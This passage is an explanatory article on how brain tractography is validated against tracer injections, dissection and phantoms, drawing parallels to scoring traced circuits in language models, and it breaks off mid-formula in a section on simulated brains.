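# Validating traced neural-network circuits against partial ground truth, with brain tractography as the comparison

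## What do brain tractography and circuit tracing reconstruct, and how is a reconstruction scored?

Tractography is a computational method for mapping the brain's nerve pathways from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). These pathways are bundles of axons, the long thin fibres that carry signals from one nerve cell to others. Neuroscientists use tractography to study how regions of the living human brain connect, and neurosurgeons use it to plan operations. Circuit tracing is a newer method from research on artificial neural networks. Researchers use it to find which internal steps of a network, such as a language model, led from a given input to a given output.

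Both methods infer a map of connections, and researchers in both fields mostly lack ground truth, meaning knowledge of the real structure obtained independently of the reconstruction. Tractography researchers have faced this problem since the late 1990s and have responded by testing their methods on animals, physical models and simulated brains, where they know at least some of the real structure. Researchers who trace circuits in neural networks have begun to do something similar.

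### From moving water to streamlines

Diffusion MRI measures the random thermal motion of water. In free water, the mean squared distance that a molecule covers along one axis grows in proportion to time:

⟨X²⟩ = 2DT

Here D is the diffusion coefficient and T is the time allowed for movement. As Le Bihan explains in *40 Years of diffusion MRI in the brain* (2026), D is about 3 × 10⁻³ mm² per second at body temperature, so in 50 milliseconds a molecule moves some 10 to 20 micrometres, which is about the size of a cell. The scanner applies magnetic gradient pulses that put moving molecules out of phase with one another. The further the water moves along the gradient, the more signal disappears:

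S(b)/S(0) = exp(−b × ADC)

S(b) is the signal with diffusion weighting, S(0) is the signal without it, and b is the strength of the weighting. ADC stands for apparent diffusion coefficient. It is called "apparent" because membranes and other barriers in tissue hinder the water's movement, and because the value depends on the scan settings as well as the tissue.

Tractography relies on water moving more easily along a bundle of axons than across it. With measurements along at least six gradient directions, software can fit a diffusion tensor **D**, a symmetric 3 × 3 matrix that gives the signal for any direction g as exp(−b gᵀ**D**g). The matrix has three perpendicular axes, and the one with the greatest diffusion is the estimate of the local fibre direction.

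Each local estimate of fibre direction covers a large number of axons. An MRI scan divides the brain into voxels, the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels, which are typically 2 mm across in diffusion scans. *The Emerging Role of Tractography in Deep Brain Stimulation* estimates that one voxel holds around 100,000 axons, and *Prevalence of white matter pathways coming into a single white matter voxel* (Schilling, Tax and colleagues, 2021) reports that it can hold several hundred thousand. The voxel's signal is the sum of the signals from all of them. Where two bundles cross, a single tensor blends their directions, and its main direction may match neither. Newer methods measure in many more directions and estimate a fibre orientation distribution, a function over the sphere that peaks in each direction where many fibres seem to run.

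That helps with crossings, but much less with bundles that run side by side in the same direction and then part, because they share one peak. Schilling and colleagues assigned well-established bundles to the individual fibre orientations in scans of 25 people, and found that more than 50–70% of the orientations in white matter carried more than one bundle. Jbabdi and Howard, in the *Proceedings for the Inaugural Meeting of the International Society for Tractography* (2026), still call recovering the layout of fibres inside a voxel an unsolved challenge, and point out that it can't be done once the data have been reduced to an orientation distribution.

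In the tracking step, the software starts at a seed point, takes a short step in the estimated direction, and repeats this from each new position until it meets a stopping rule, such as reaching the edge of the white matter. The resulting curve is called a streamline, and a group of streamlines that represents one pathway is called a bundle. Deterministic tracking always follows the best estimate of the direction. Probabilistic tracking draws each direction at random from the range that the data allow and repeats this many times to produce a spread of possible paths (Sotiropoulos and Zalesky, *Building connectomes using diffusion MRI*, 2017).

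Le Bihan calls tractography "inferential, not photographic". If a voxel has several peaks, the algorithm must choose one, usually by a crude rule such as preferring the smallest bend. After a wrong choice, every later step starts from the wrong place. Tractography also can't show which way a pathway carries signals, because water moving in opposite directions gives the same measurement.

### What a circuit is

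Most current language models are transformers, which take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and produce new tokens one at a time. At each token position, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers updates in turn. Each layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between positions, so the numbers at the end of a sentence can depend on a word near its start. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, processes the information within each position using simple units called neurons. The numbers that a particular input produces inside the network are called activations. The weights are fixed numbers, learned in training, that determine how each layer transforms its input.

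A typical neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several seemingly unrelated things, which makes it hard to read a mechanism off individual neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or learned units in the activations that they can each treat as one meaningful variable, such as "this is about Texas". A circuit is a subgraph of the network's computation that someone proposes as the mechanism of a behaviour. It consists of features or other components and the influences between them.

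*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), for example, examines how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". The model could take two steps (Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin) or use a direct association between Dallas and Austin learned in training. The paper traces the computation in a more interpretable substitute for the model, built from trained components called transcoders, and presents the result as an attribution graph. The graph contains both routes. On the two-step route, "Dallas" features promote "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin".

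Researchers can test the consequences of this claim in the original model. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, while features for naming a capital hardly changed. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" in its place, the model answered "Sacramento".

So a circuit asserts rather more than a bundle does. A bundle stands for a physical path between two regions, with no direction of travel. A circuit is a statement about what causes what, in which order, on some set of inputs. (When several circuits fit the same model, researchers disagree about what would make one of them the true one.)

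### Why nobody can look up the answer

Anatomists can follow axons directly in animals by injecting a tracer, a substance that nerve cells take up and transport along their axons, into one region of the brain. In the protocol from *Post mortem mapping of connectional anatomy for the validation of diffusion MRI* (Yendiki, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2021), the animal lives for another twelve to fourteen days. Researchers then preserve its brain, cut it into slices 50 micrometres thick, stain one slice in eight and look for the labelled fibres under a microscope. They cannot do this to people. For human brains, the main alternative is to dissect tissue after death, freezing and thawing it first so that the fibre bundles come loose. As a result, anatomists know the main pathways of the human brain but not the complete course of all the small bundles within them.

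With a neural network the situation is nearly the reverse. A researcher who has the model can read every weight, record every activation, and change either at will, but has no blueprint of how the network works. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) stress in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process, not the mechanisms it produces. The obvious units (neurons, attention heads, whole layers) do not correspond to the steps of the computation either. In one example from their review, a small transformer learned to use Fourier transforms for modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. Researchers worked this out only in retrospect, even though every number in the network had been open to inspection.

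Researchers have complete wiring data for a neural network but lack most of it for the brain. The difficulty in a network is identifying which of an enormous number of possible influences make up a mechanism.

Both fields have only partial ground truth, meaning reliable knowledge of part of the structure or of a stand-in for it. In brain tractography, a tracer injection shows the connections of one site in one animal, in real tissue. A phantom is a stand-in, a physical object or simulated data set whose fibre layout is fully known because someone designed it. Yendiki and colleagues explain that phantoms are good for exposing the general limits of tractography and for comparing methods, but a method's success on a phantom cannot show which of the bundles it finds in a real brain are true. Neural networks offer close counterparts to both. Researchers can intervene on the real model and learn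 something about a few of its parts, or they can build or train a small network with a planted circuit, which they know completely but which isn't the model they want to explain.

*Millennium Pathways for Tractography* (Descoteaux, Schilling and colleagues, 2025), a roadmap from several dozen specialists, says that tractography still lacks a widely accepted ground truth for structural connectivity, and that most validation studies rely on a single specimen or a highly selected sample. It also lists defining a valid "connection" as an open challenge.

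### Validation and its substitutes

*Tractography validation Part 1* (Dyrby, Fieremans and colleagues, 2025) defines tractography validation as assessing and quantifying the relationship between anatomy and tractography. The anatomical evidence must come from a source other than tractography. Validating a traced circuit similarly means comparing it with the mechanism the network actually uses. Three other checks are easier to run, and people often use them when ground truth is unavailable.

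Reproducibility is how closely a method's results agree with each other or with the results of other methods. It can be high. In *Tract Specific Reproducibility of Tractography Based Morphology and Diffusion Metrics*, repeated scanning sessions gave average overlap scores between 0.75 and 0.92 (where 1 is perfect agreement) for the central portions of five tracts. But a method can make the same mistake every time. Sotiropoulos and Zalesky note that probabilistic tracking generally gives more reproducible networks than deterministic tracking, but that this can come with lower accuracy. Different laboratories can also agree on a wrong result. In *The challenge of mapping the human connectome based on diffusion tractography*, Maier-Hein, Neher and colleagues (2017) gave research groups simulated scans of a brain with 25 known bundles, and received 96 reconstructions from 20 groups. Most of the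 reconstructions agreed on 64 bundles, but 41 of these (64%) did not exist in the simulated brain.

Visual plausibility is an unreliable test in the same data. The false bundles were often thick and coherent, and several resembled tracts that anatomists have described or argued about, so an expert judging by eye would have had good reason to accept them. Traced circuits have the same problem, perhaps to a greater degree, because a person usually labels the features, and well-chosen labels can make a sequence of features convincing. Lindsey and colleagues guarded against this to some extent by fixing their labels and groupings before they measured the effects of their interventions.

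Goodness of fit is the most tempting of these substitutes because it is quantitative and uses real data, but a good fit cannot single out the right set of pathways. The method computes the scan signal that the reconstructed pathways should produce, then discards streamlines that do not help explain the measured signal. *A new method for accurate in vivo mapping of human brain connections* (Schiavi, Ocampo-Pineda et al., 2020) tested three filters of this type on a simulated data set where probabilistic tracking had found all 27 real bundles and 441 false ones. The filters left 429, 393 and 342 of the false bundles in place, because very different sets of pathways can produce nearly the same signal. Similarly, a traced circuit can reproduce a network's outputs without matching its internal steps, since different steps can lead to the same answer.

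### Counting hits and errors

Once there is some ground truth, scoring begins with a two-by-two table. Suppose 20 of 200 possible connections between regions are real, and a method reports 34 connections.

| | Connection exists | Connection absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 16 (true positives, TP) | 18 (false positives, FP) | 34 |
| Not reported | 4 (false negatives, FN) | 162 (true negatives, TN) | 166 |
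| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Four scores follow from it:

- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real connections found: TP/(TP + FN) = 16/20 = 0.80.
- Specificity is the share of absent connections correctly left out: TN/(TN + FP) = 162/180 = 0.90.
- Precision is the share of reported connections that are real: TP/(TP + FP) = 16/34 = 0.47.
- Youden's J combines the first two: sensitivity + specificity − 1 = 0.70. It is 1 for a perfect method and 0 for one that does no better than guessing.

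The invented method has a specificity of 90%, yet more than half of the connections it reports are false. Absent connections outnumber real ones nine to one, so the 10% of them that it wrongly reports outnumber the real connections it finds. The simulated-brain challenge shows the same effect. Maier-Hein and colleagues counted 1,275 possible pairings of bundle endpoints, only 25 of them real. The average reconstruction had a specificity of 93% and a precision of 23%.

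Precision can also be higher than specificity. *The Complex Hodological Architecture of the Macaque Dorsal Intraparietal Areas* compared tractography with tracer injections at four sites in the monkey brain and found 107 true positives, 5 false negatives, 44 true negatives and 36 false positives. Sensitivity was 0.96 and specificity was 0.55, but precision was 0.75 because most of the candidate connections were real. Specificity or precision alone is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the share of candidate connections that are real.

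Precision and recall are much more informative than specificity for scoring circuits. If a network has a million possible edges and the true circuit has 1,000, a method that reports 1,000 edges, all of them wrong, still has a specificity of 99.9%.

The table also requires values for all four cells, which partial ground truth often cannot provide. After one tracer injection, only the connections of the injected site can go into the table. If the reference misses real connections, a method that finds them will have them wrongly counted as false positives.

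### Scoring shape, and moving the threshold

Finding a bundle is one thing and recovering its full extent is another. Let T be the set of voxels in the true bundle and R the set of voxels that the matching streamlines pass through. Then

overlap = |R ∩ T| / |T|

overreach = |R \ T| / |T|

where |R ∩ T| counts the voxels in both sets and |R \ T| counts those in the reconstruction that lie outside the true bundle. Both have the true volume as denominator. If a true bundle fills 1,000 voxels and the streamlines cover 600 of these plus 300 others, overlap is 60% and overreach is 30%. The two tend to rise together. Across the challenge submissions Maier-Hein and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between them, with averages of 36% for overlap and 29% for overreach.

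The Dice coefficient puts both kinds of error into one number:

Dice = 2|R ∩ T| / (|R| + |T|)

The Dice coefficient runs from 0 for no shared voxels to 1 for identical sets. In the example it is 1,200/1,900, or 0.63. A reconstruction that covered 500 of the true voxels and nothing else would score higher, at 0.67, despite being less complete, so it helps to report overlap and overreach as well. For a table of connections, the same formula becomes 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), which gives 0.59 in the invented case. It also matters which two sets are being compared. *Diffusion tensor imaging tractography of the optic radiation for epilepsy surgical planning* reports Dice scores between the results of two tracking methods. Neither set is ground truth, so these scores measure only how well the methods agree. The session-to-session scores mentioned earlier were also Dice coefficients.

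Most methods have a threshold, such as the minimum number of streamlines that counts as a connection. Raising it removes false connections but eventually removes real ones too. In the data of Schiavi and colleagues, the unfiltered reconstruction contained all 27 real bundles and 441 false ones, which gave a sensitivity of 100%, a specificity of 25.8% and a J of about 0.26. Removing the bundles with the fewest streamlines raised J to at most 0.72, at which point 120 false bundles remained and two real ones were gone.

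A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity against the false-positive rate (1 − specificity) as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. Random guessing gives the diagonal, and J is the curve's height above the diagonal at a given threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen real connection above a randomly chosen absent one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

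AUC is convenient for comparing methods whose thresholds mean different things, but methods with similar AUCs can produce different reconstructions. In *Microscopy-informed structural connectivity mapping in the in vivo human brain*, a neural network trained with microscopy data reached an AUC of 0.916 against tracer data from macaques, and a conventional method reached 0.911. The pathways they reconstructed were visibly different, and the neural network produced fewer false positives at one fixed threshold.

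## How accurate is tractography when compared with tracers and dissected tissue?

In monkeys, tractography finds most of the connections that tracers show, but it also reports many that tracers do not detect. Yendiki and colleagues reviewed studies that compared the two methods one pair of brain areas at a time, and the studies' results agree fairly well. At thresholds that gave a specificity of around 60%, most studies found a sensitivity of 60–70%, and a later one with newer algorithms found 60–80%. Several of these studies scanned a preserved brain for a day or more, which is impossible with a patient, so the figures probably overstate the accuracy of ordinary clinical tractography.

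### From an injection to a map

Grisot, Haber and Yendiki (2021), in *Diffusion MRI and anatomic tracing in the same brain*, followed a single injection in a single macaque. They injected 40–50 nanolitres of a dye called Lucifer Yellow into the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain. (The cortex is the folded outer layer where most of the connections in this section begin and end.)

Nerve cells carry an anterograde tracer from the cell body to the far end of the axon, so it shows where the injected region sends its signals. They carry a retrograde tracer from the axon's endings back to the cell body, so it shows which regions send signals to the injected one. The tracer Lucifer Yellow moves in both directions.

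Twelve days later, the researchers removed the brain, preserved it and scanned it before cutting it. Removal and preservation change the tissue, so a scan taken afterwards matches the microscope slides better than one taken in life. Water diffuses about a quarter as fast in preserved tissue as in living tissue, so the scan needs much stronger diffusion weighting. This scan took 48 hours and produced 514 diffusion-weighted images with voxels 0.7 mm across.

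The team then froze and sliced the brain, photographing the exposed face of the block before each cut. They treated one slice every 400 micrometres with antibodies that bind to the dye and a stain that turns it black. They outlined the labelled bundles under a microscope and joined the outlines from slice to slice into a three-dimensional model.

The last step, registration, brings the model and the scan into the same coordinates. Cutting and staining distort each slice, so software first fits the stained slice to a photograph of it taken before the cut. It then stacks the photographs into a volume and fits that volume to the MRI. The same transformations place the injection site in the scan, where it becomes the seed region for tractography. A voxel that streamlines reach is then scored as a true positive if the tracer also reached it, and as a false positive if it did not.

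Many tracer studies don't map the paths that axons take. With a retrograde tracer, researchers can count the labelled cell bodies in each area of the cortex and tabulate which areas project to the injected one, and how strongly. Such a table can show that a connection found by tractography is false, but not where the streamlines left the real path. Yendiki and colleagues consider it reasonable to compare these tables with scans of other animals, because the general pattern of connections varies little between brains. They hold that a voxel-by-voxel comparison requires tracer data and a scan from the same brain.

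### Better scans did not remove the errors

In *Anatomical Accuracy of Diffusion MRI Tractography*, Thomas, Ye and colleagues (2014) used an exceptionally high-quality scan to test the hope that tractography's mistakes came mainly from poor scans. They scanned a dead rhesus macaque's brain for 72 hours, in 121 directions, with voxels a quarter of a millimetre across. They estimated that a scan of comparable quality in a living person would take more than 1,000 hours on a clinical machine.

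The researchers used a published atlas of tracer injections in other monkeys as their reference. They ran four tractography methods from each of two seed regions. One method fits a single tensor in each voxel, and the other three allow several fibre directions. The researchers matched slices of the scan to slices in the atlas, laid a grid over them, and checked whether tracer and streamlines agreed in each cell.

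Methods with high sensitivity had low specificity. The three more elaborate methods found more of the real pathway than the single tensor did, and also added more false territory. The method and settings that worked best from one seed region were not the best from the other, and the results depended heavily on choices such as the sharpest bend that the software allowed. This is awkward in practice, because it means that someone who tunes a method on a well-known pathway cannot assume that the settings will suit an unknown one. (The later IronTract challenge, which also used two injection sites, ran into the same problem.)

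Thomas and colleagues concluded that tractography's limits are intrinsic and that better data alone will not remove them. Two seed regions, one scan and an atlas made from other animals are thin evidence for such a broad conclusion, but later work supports the part about data quality. Yendiki and colleagues cite a comparison in which raising the b-value, the strength of the diffusion weighting, from 1,477 to 8,040 made no visible difference to the ROC curve. Grisot and colleagues also found that the scanning scheme mattered less than the choice of tracking method.

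### Where streamlines leave the real path

Researchers can locate tractography's errors when they have tracer and scan data from the same brain. Grisot and colleagues combined six ways of estimating fibre directions with several scanning schemes and both deterministic and probabilistic tracking. The places where most combinations failed were those where axons fan out, branch or turn.

One example is the route from the frontal pole to the temporal lobe. The labelled axons ran backwards through a sheet of white matter called the external capsule, turned sideways into a bundle called the uncinate fasciculus, and soon turned sharply again. Most streamlines continued along the external capsule. Some made the first turn, but none completed the second at the thresholds that the researchers examined. Every method that could represent several directions had detected a peak pointing towards the uncinate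 fasciculus at the first turn, but the tracking software missed the turn because it favours the direction with the smallest bend. Sharper peaks would not have helped, because the local data look the same whether two bundles cross there or one bundle turns.

The same bias towards straight lines also creates false paths. The corpus callosum, the large bridge between the two halves of the brain, curves towards the other side. At that curve, streamlines from many of the methods continued straight into neighbouring structures that the tracer never entered, some even at a strict threshold. A threshold high enough to remove these false paths would also have removed real branches. A majority vote among methods would have kept the false paths because the methods shared the error.

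Missed connections were just as much of a problem. At the usual default settings, tractography missed several of the main branches leaving the injection site, and Grisot and colleagues could recover the three largest only by accepting about three times the false-positive rate. Deterministic tracking was mostly more sensitive than probabilistic tracking at strict thresholds, but probabilistic tracking was clearly better at relaxed ones. Several earlier studies, including an analysis linked to the 3D-VoTEM challenge, had compared the two methods at their default settings and found that deterministic tracking makes fewer false connections while probabilistic tracking recovers more of the true ones. Grisot and colleagues argue that such comparisons reflect the default thresholds more than the methods.

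They also found that goodness of fit did not reliably predict accuracy. One of their models fitted data collected at a single b-value better than data collected at many, but it produced about equally accurate pathways from both.

### Presence, strength and distance

Work on a single injection shows how tractography fails at particular places, but researchers need many injections to measure how often it gets a connection right. In *Using Diffusion Tractography to Predict Cortical Connection Strength and Distance*, Donahue, Sotiropoulos and colleagues (2016) took published results from retrograde injections into 29 areas of the macaque cortex. They compared these with probabilistic tractography in preserved brains from a macaque and a vervet, another Old World monkey. Since tractography does not reveal the direction of a connection, they averaged the tracer results for the two directions, which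 left 406 pairs of areas to score.

In a smaller study, *The Complex Hodological Architecture of the Macaque Dorsal Intraparietal Areas*, Caminiti, Girard and colleagues (2021) placed four retrograde injections along one bank of the intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the upper back of the brain that helps to guide hand movements by sight. They looked for labelled cells in 48 areas, which gives 4 × 48 = 192 possible connections, and ran tractography on a scan of another animal. The counts below are for the larger study's macaque scan, using tractography without a threshold, and for the intraparietal study.

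| | 29 areas across the cortex | Four sites in the intraparietal sulcus |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 309 | 107 |
| False negatives | 13 | 5 |
| False positives | 76 | 36 |
| True negatives | 8 | 44 |
| Sensitivity | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Specificity | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Real connections as a share of all candidates | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Youden's J | 0.05 | 0.51 |

(The text of the intraparietal study mentions 113 connections with labelled cells, while its true positives and false negatives add up to 112. The four counts do add up to 192, so the 113 is probably a slip. If there were one more missed connection, sensitivity would fall only from 0.955 to 0.947.)

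Sensitivity was the same in the two studies and precision was similar, but only in the intraparietal study was tractography much more precise than simply declaring every pair connected. In the larger study, 322 of the 406 pairs were connected, so declaring them all connected would give a precision of 0.79, and tractography reached 0.80. In the intraparietal study, the same approach would give 0.58, and tractography reached 0.75.

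The larger study's result is better when a threshold is applied. At the threshold where sensitivity and specificity were equal, Donahue and colleagues found that both were about 0.65, which gives a J of 0.30. The area under the ROC curve was 0.71. They describe tractography as a fair detector of connections between areas, which seems about right.

They also asked whether tractography can measure how strong a connection is. For the tracer data, they defined strength as the share of all labelled cells outside the injected area that lie in a given source area. These shares range over five orders of magnitude, so they used logarithms. For tractography, they used a similar share of streamlines. Among the connections that both methods found, the two measures had a correlation of 0.59, meaning they shared about 35% of their variance.

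Distance accounted for most of that agreement. Nearby areas tend to have strong connections, and streamlines also reach them more easily than distant ones, so the two measures would agree to some extent even if tractography detected nothing beyond proximity. When Donahue and colleagues removed the effect of distance, the correlation fell to 0.22, which explains about 5% of the variance. When they kept the effect of distance but left out the strongest quarter of connections, the correlation fell to 0.28.

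The average length of the streamlines between two areas correlated at 0.84 with the distances that the tracer researchers had reported. There were no false positives or false negatives for connections shorter than 20 mm. Errors became more common as the paths grew longer, although detection remained reasonably good up to 60 or 70 mm. The human cortex is about ten times as large as the monkeys', but Donahue and colleagues think that accuracy in humans could in principle be higher or lower.

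Tractography did somewhat better on connection strength in the intraparietal study. On average, it gave 90.4% of its connection weight to connections where the tracers had labelled cells, so the 36 false positives shared less than a tenth of the weight. The overall correlation between streamline weights and cell counts was 0.65. This figure is slightly inflated, because the researchers moved a window along the sulcus and, for each injection, used the position with the highest correlation. But the four best positions were in the same front-to-back order as the four injections, which would be unlikely if tractography were detecting only noise.

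### Errors in the reference

All of these scores use the tracer results as the correct answer. Tracer results are the best evidence available, but they contain errors, some of which make tractography look less accurate than it is.

*Validation of High-Resolution Tractography Against In Vivo Tracing* (Azadbakht, Parkes and colleagues, 2015) compared tractography of the visual cortex in two macaque brains with a wiring map that Daniel Felleman and David Van Essen had compiled from tracer studies in 1991. With the best settings, tractography agreed with the map on about 74% of connections. Tractography also found eighteen connections in all four hemispheres that were missing from the map. A newer tracer study had tested nine of them, and eight were real.

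The old map had listed only some of the eighteen connections as definitely absent and the rest as uncertain. The newer study had tested six of the definitely absent ones and found that five exist. Forty connections on the map were missing from the tractography in every hemisphere, and the newer study had tested ten of those and confirmed that eight exist. In this comparison, then, the missed connections were mostly real errors, but most of the "false" connections that had been checked do exist.

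These eighteen cases don't show that tractography's false positives are usually real, because they were the most consistent ones and researchers had checked only half of them. Even a pair picked at random from the macaque cortex would probably be connected, since 79% of all pairs were connected in the tracer data that Donahue and colleagues used.

Some of the false positives in the intraparietal table may also be real connections. Tractography linked all four injection sites to a neighbouring area, LIP, where the tracers had labelled no cells, but earlier tracer studies had reported connections between LIP and this region. If all four links are real, precision rises from 0.75 to 0.78 and specificity from 0.55 to 0.58. The tracers were also retrograde, so they could show only the inputs to each site. If tractography correctly traced a pathway that only carries signals away from a site, that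 pathway would still count as a false positive.

Tracers can also show connections that the injected region doesn't have, because axons that merely pass through the injection site may take up the dye. Researchers often can't tell exactly how far the dye spread before cells absorbed it, and both uptake and transport vary. Donahue and colleagues note that repeated injections into the same part of the same area give connection strengths that differ from the average by about a factor of ten. Some of this is real variation between animals, but no method could correlate perfectly with a reference that varies so much. Newer viral tracers avoid some of these problems in rodents, but Yendiki and colleagues describe such methods as difficult and costly in monkeys like the macaque.

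Registration adds a further source of error. If a stained slice sits half a millimetre out of place, voxels at the edge of a bundle will count as mistakes even though the streamlines were right. In tracer data, a person can see when two slices do not line up because the same labelled axons appear in slice after slice, which isn't possible with a stain that colours every fibre.

Some studies compare the tracer from one animal with the scan of another. Grisot and colleagues measured the effect of this by transferring the tracer map from their injected macaque to the scans of 13 others. To estimate the noise, they split scans of the same brain into two halves and compared the results, and found that sensitivity differed by about 5%. It often differed much more between the injected animal and the others.

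When the results were averaged over the 13 brains, the main conclusions held, including the advantage of probabilistic tracking at relaxed thresholds. With any single brain, the ranking of two methods could reverse, even though the researchers had the benefit of a scan of the injected brain to help align the others. This is a reason to treat the detailed rankings in Thomas and colleagues with caution, because that study compared one scan with an atlas from other animals.

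Comparing tracers and scans from different animals should affect tables of connected areas less, but it may still affect them. Yendiki and colleagues describe a study that used a tracer and a scan from the same squirrel monkey, and the correlation between the two tables ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. The monkey studies that combined different animals reported correlations of 0.25 to 0.59. The analyses also differed in other ways, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from mixing animals.

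The most basic limitation of these references is that they cover little of the brain. Grisot and colleagues had one injection site, and Thomas and colleagues had two seed regions. Even the large data set that Donahue and colleagues used covers only 29 of the 91 areas on its map of the cortex.

### From monkeys to human tissue

Researchers don't inject tracers into people, so part of the case for human tractography rests on the similarity between monkey and human brains. The position of a small bundle varies between brains, but its position relative to its neighbours varies much less. For example, three bundles from the front of the macaque brain run through a pathway called the internal capsule in the same top-to-bottom order as the areas they come from. Tractography reproduces this order in both macaques and living people.

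When tractography in humans disagrees with tracers in monkeys, the cause could be an error or a real difference between the species. Yendiki and colleagues suggest scanning monkeys to help decide. If diffusion MRI also disagrees with the tracers in monkeys, a scanning error is more likely. Tracer work in monkeys predicts several projections from the frontal pole. These appeared consistently in two volunteers on a scanner with unusually strong gradients, but many were missing in two volunteers on a conventional scanner. This suggests that the missing projections were scanning errors, although the comparison included only four people.

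For direct evidence, anatomists use the freezing and dissection technique that Joseph Klingler developed in the 1930s. They keep the brain in formalin for at least two months, freeze it for about a week and then thaw it. Ice crystals form between the fibres and push them apart, so the anatomist can peel away one bundle after another with a wooden spatula, using a microscope if the fibres are very fine.

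Dissection can expose connections that tractography misses. In fetal brains, it revealed several major pathways at earlier stages of pregnancy than diffusion MRI had. Dissection is a weaker check on false positives because the anatomist needs to know the anatomy well to separate the bundles, and expectations can influence what the anatomist finds. Maier-Hein and colleagues point out that dissection shares some of tractography's weaknesses, both near the cortex and where fibres are arranged in complex ways. In such places, agreement between the two methods is weak evidence because both could be wrong for the same reason.

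Most studies also compare dissections with scans of other people, and only by eye. That makes disagreements hard to interpret, because dissections differ from one another. Yendiki and colleagues mention a study of 12 specimens in which a large bundle called the superior longitudinal fasciculus had two parts in ten specimens and three in the other two.

Dyes offer more precision over a much smaller range. DiI, a fluorescent dye that dissolves in cell membranes and spreads along them, works in preserved tissue because it does not need living cells to transport it. It spreads slowly, so it can follow axons only over short distances and cannot replace a tracer that travels the length of a pathway. Grisot and colleagues list it among the methods for checking local fibre directions.

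Several other techniques serve the same purpose. A myelin stain colours the fatty sheath around axons, so it shows the fibres that run through a slice. Polarization microscopy and optical coherence tomography detect fibre directions from the way unstained tissue affects light. Researchers can also make a block of tissue transparent and add fluorescent dyes. All of these techniques work on human tissue and show detail far smaller than a voxel. They show which fibre directions are present at a location, but generally not where each fibre starts or ends.

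Researchers have used optical imaging of human samples to test the fibre directions that diffusion MRI estimates. Grisot and colleagues report that, in their laboratory's earlier work, a scan at a single b-value with a well-chosen analysis method came within 10% of the accuracy of a far more demanding scan. That work also suggested that smaller voxels could reduce errors where fibres branch. These tests cover only the fibre directions that tractography starts from, and accurate directions do not guarantee a correct pathway. In the macaque, most streamlines went past the entrance to the uncinate fasciculus even though the data contained the right direction there.

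## What do phantoms and simulated brains reveal about false tracts?

Researchers can use a phantom to check a whole map, not just the connections of one injection site, because any tract its builders did not include is false. In phantom tests, tractography has often produced several false tracts for every real one, and giving the software perfect local fibre directions does not remove them. The tests are less useful for predicting how many false tracts a real person's scan will produce, because the counts depend a good deal on how the organisers built and scored the phantom.

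### A brain slice made of acrylic fibre

The best-known physical phantom comes from the FiberCup, a contest held at a medical imaging conference in London in 2009. *A diffusion hardware phantom looking like a coronal brain slice*, by Poupon, Laribiere and colleagues, describes the phantom, a flat model of a vertical slice through the brain from ear to ear. The makers laid acrylic quilting fibres 20 micrometres thick in a polyurethane mould. Fibres would pile up to two or three times the normal depth where bundles cross, so the makers skipped the crossings in alternate layers. They pressed a matching mould on top until there were about 1,900 fibres per square millimetre everywhere, and filled the container with water under vacuum to keep out air bubbles, which would spoil the scan.

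*Quantitative Evaluation of 10 Tractography Algorithms on a Realistic Diffusion MR Phantom* (Fillard, Descoteaux and colleagues, 2011) describes a contest that used a phantom with seven bundles. The bundles cross in three places and split in three others, and in one place two bundles touch and separate without crossing. Contestants received the scans and 16 starting points, but not the layout. They had to return one curve for each point, and the organisers compared its position, direction and curvature with those of the true path.

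From 14 of the 16 points, at least one of the ten methods took a wrong route. The other two points lay on an isolated U-shaped bundle that crosses no others. Only one method took the right route from every point, and it alone used the scan with larger voxels and less noise, out of the two available. The overall winner, which fitted all the paths to the data together instead of tracing them one by one, went wrong once. The three methods that used a single tensor in each voxel did worst at the crossings, as expected.

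Sixteen curves show little about false tracts in the rest of the phantom, so in *Tractometer*, Côté, Girard and colleagues (2013) ran tractography across the whole phantom and recorded which end regions the streamlines joined. Of the 57,096 combinations of scan, model and tracking settings they tried, 6,360 found all seven real bundles. The combination with the best coverage filled 91.8% of the real bundles' volume but also produced 33 of the 39 possible false bundles.

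Eight combinations found all seven real bundles and no false ones. In the best of these, about 84% of the streamlines stopped before linking any two regions, and coverage of the real bundles was among the poorest. Poupon and colleagues had reported that probabilistic tracking recovered every bundle in their phantom. Thousands of the later combinations also found every real bundle, so this result is weak evidence of accuracy unless someone also counts the false bundles.

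The FiberCup phantom is an imperfect model of tissue. Water moves around its solid acrylic fibres but not inside them, so the movement is less directional than in white matter, and Fillard and colleagues point out that this puts tensor methods at a disadvantage. *D-BRAIN*, which presents a simulated brain, repeats this criticism and adds that the phantom's geometry is far simpler than that of a human brain. Physical phantoms are also limited to shapes that people can build. The FiberCup's makers had to squeeze stretched fibres between two solid plates, so every bundle lies in one plane.

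### Simulating a scan from chosen bundles

A simulated phantom avoids that restriction. Maier-Hein and colleagues made the simulated brain for the 2015 challenge of the International Society for Magnetic Resonance in Medicine (ISMRM) from a high-quality scan of one volunteer in the Human Connectome Project, a large study of brain connections. They ran tractography on the scan six times and pooled the results, which gave more than five million streamlines. A radiologist then picked out the simulated brain's 25 known bundles from these streamlines.

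Many of these streamlines were jagged or stopped too early. To clean them up, the team simulated a scan of each bundle alone, with nothing crossing it, and ran tracking on that scan. The resulting bundles were smooth and complete, and together filled 71% of the white matter.

The next step was to calculate the signal that a scanner would record from these bundles. The simulation divides tissue into parts in which water moves differently. If **n** is the direction of the fibres, and **g** and b are again the gradient direction and the diffusion weighting, the remaining fraction of the signal is

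inside axons: exp(−b d (**g**·**n**)²)

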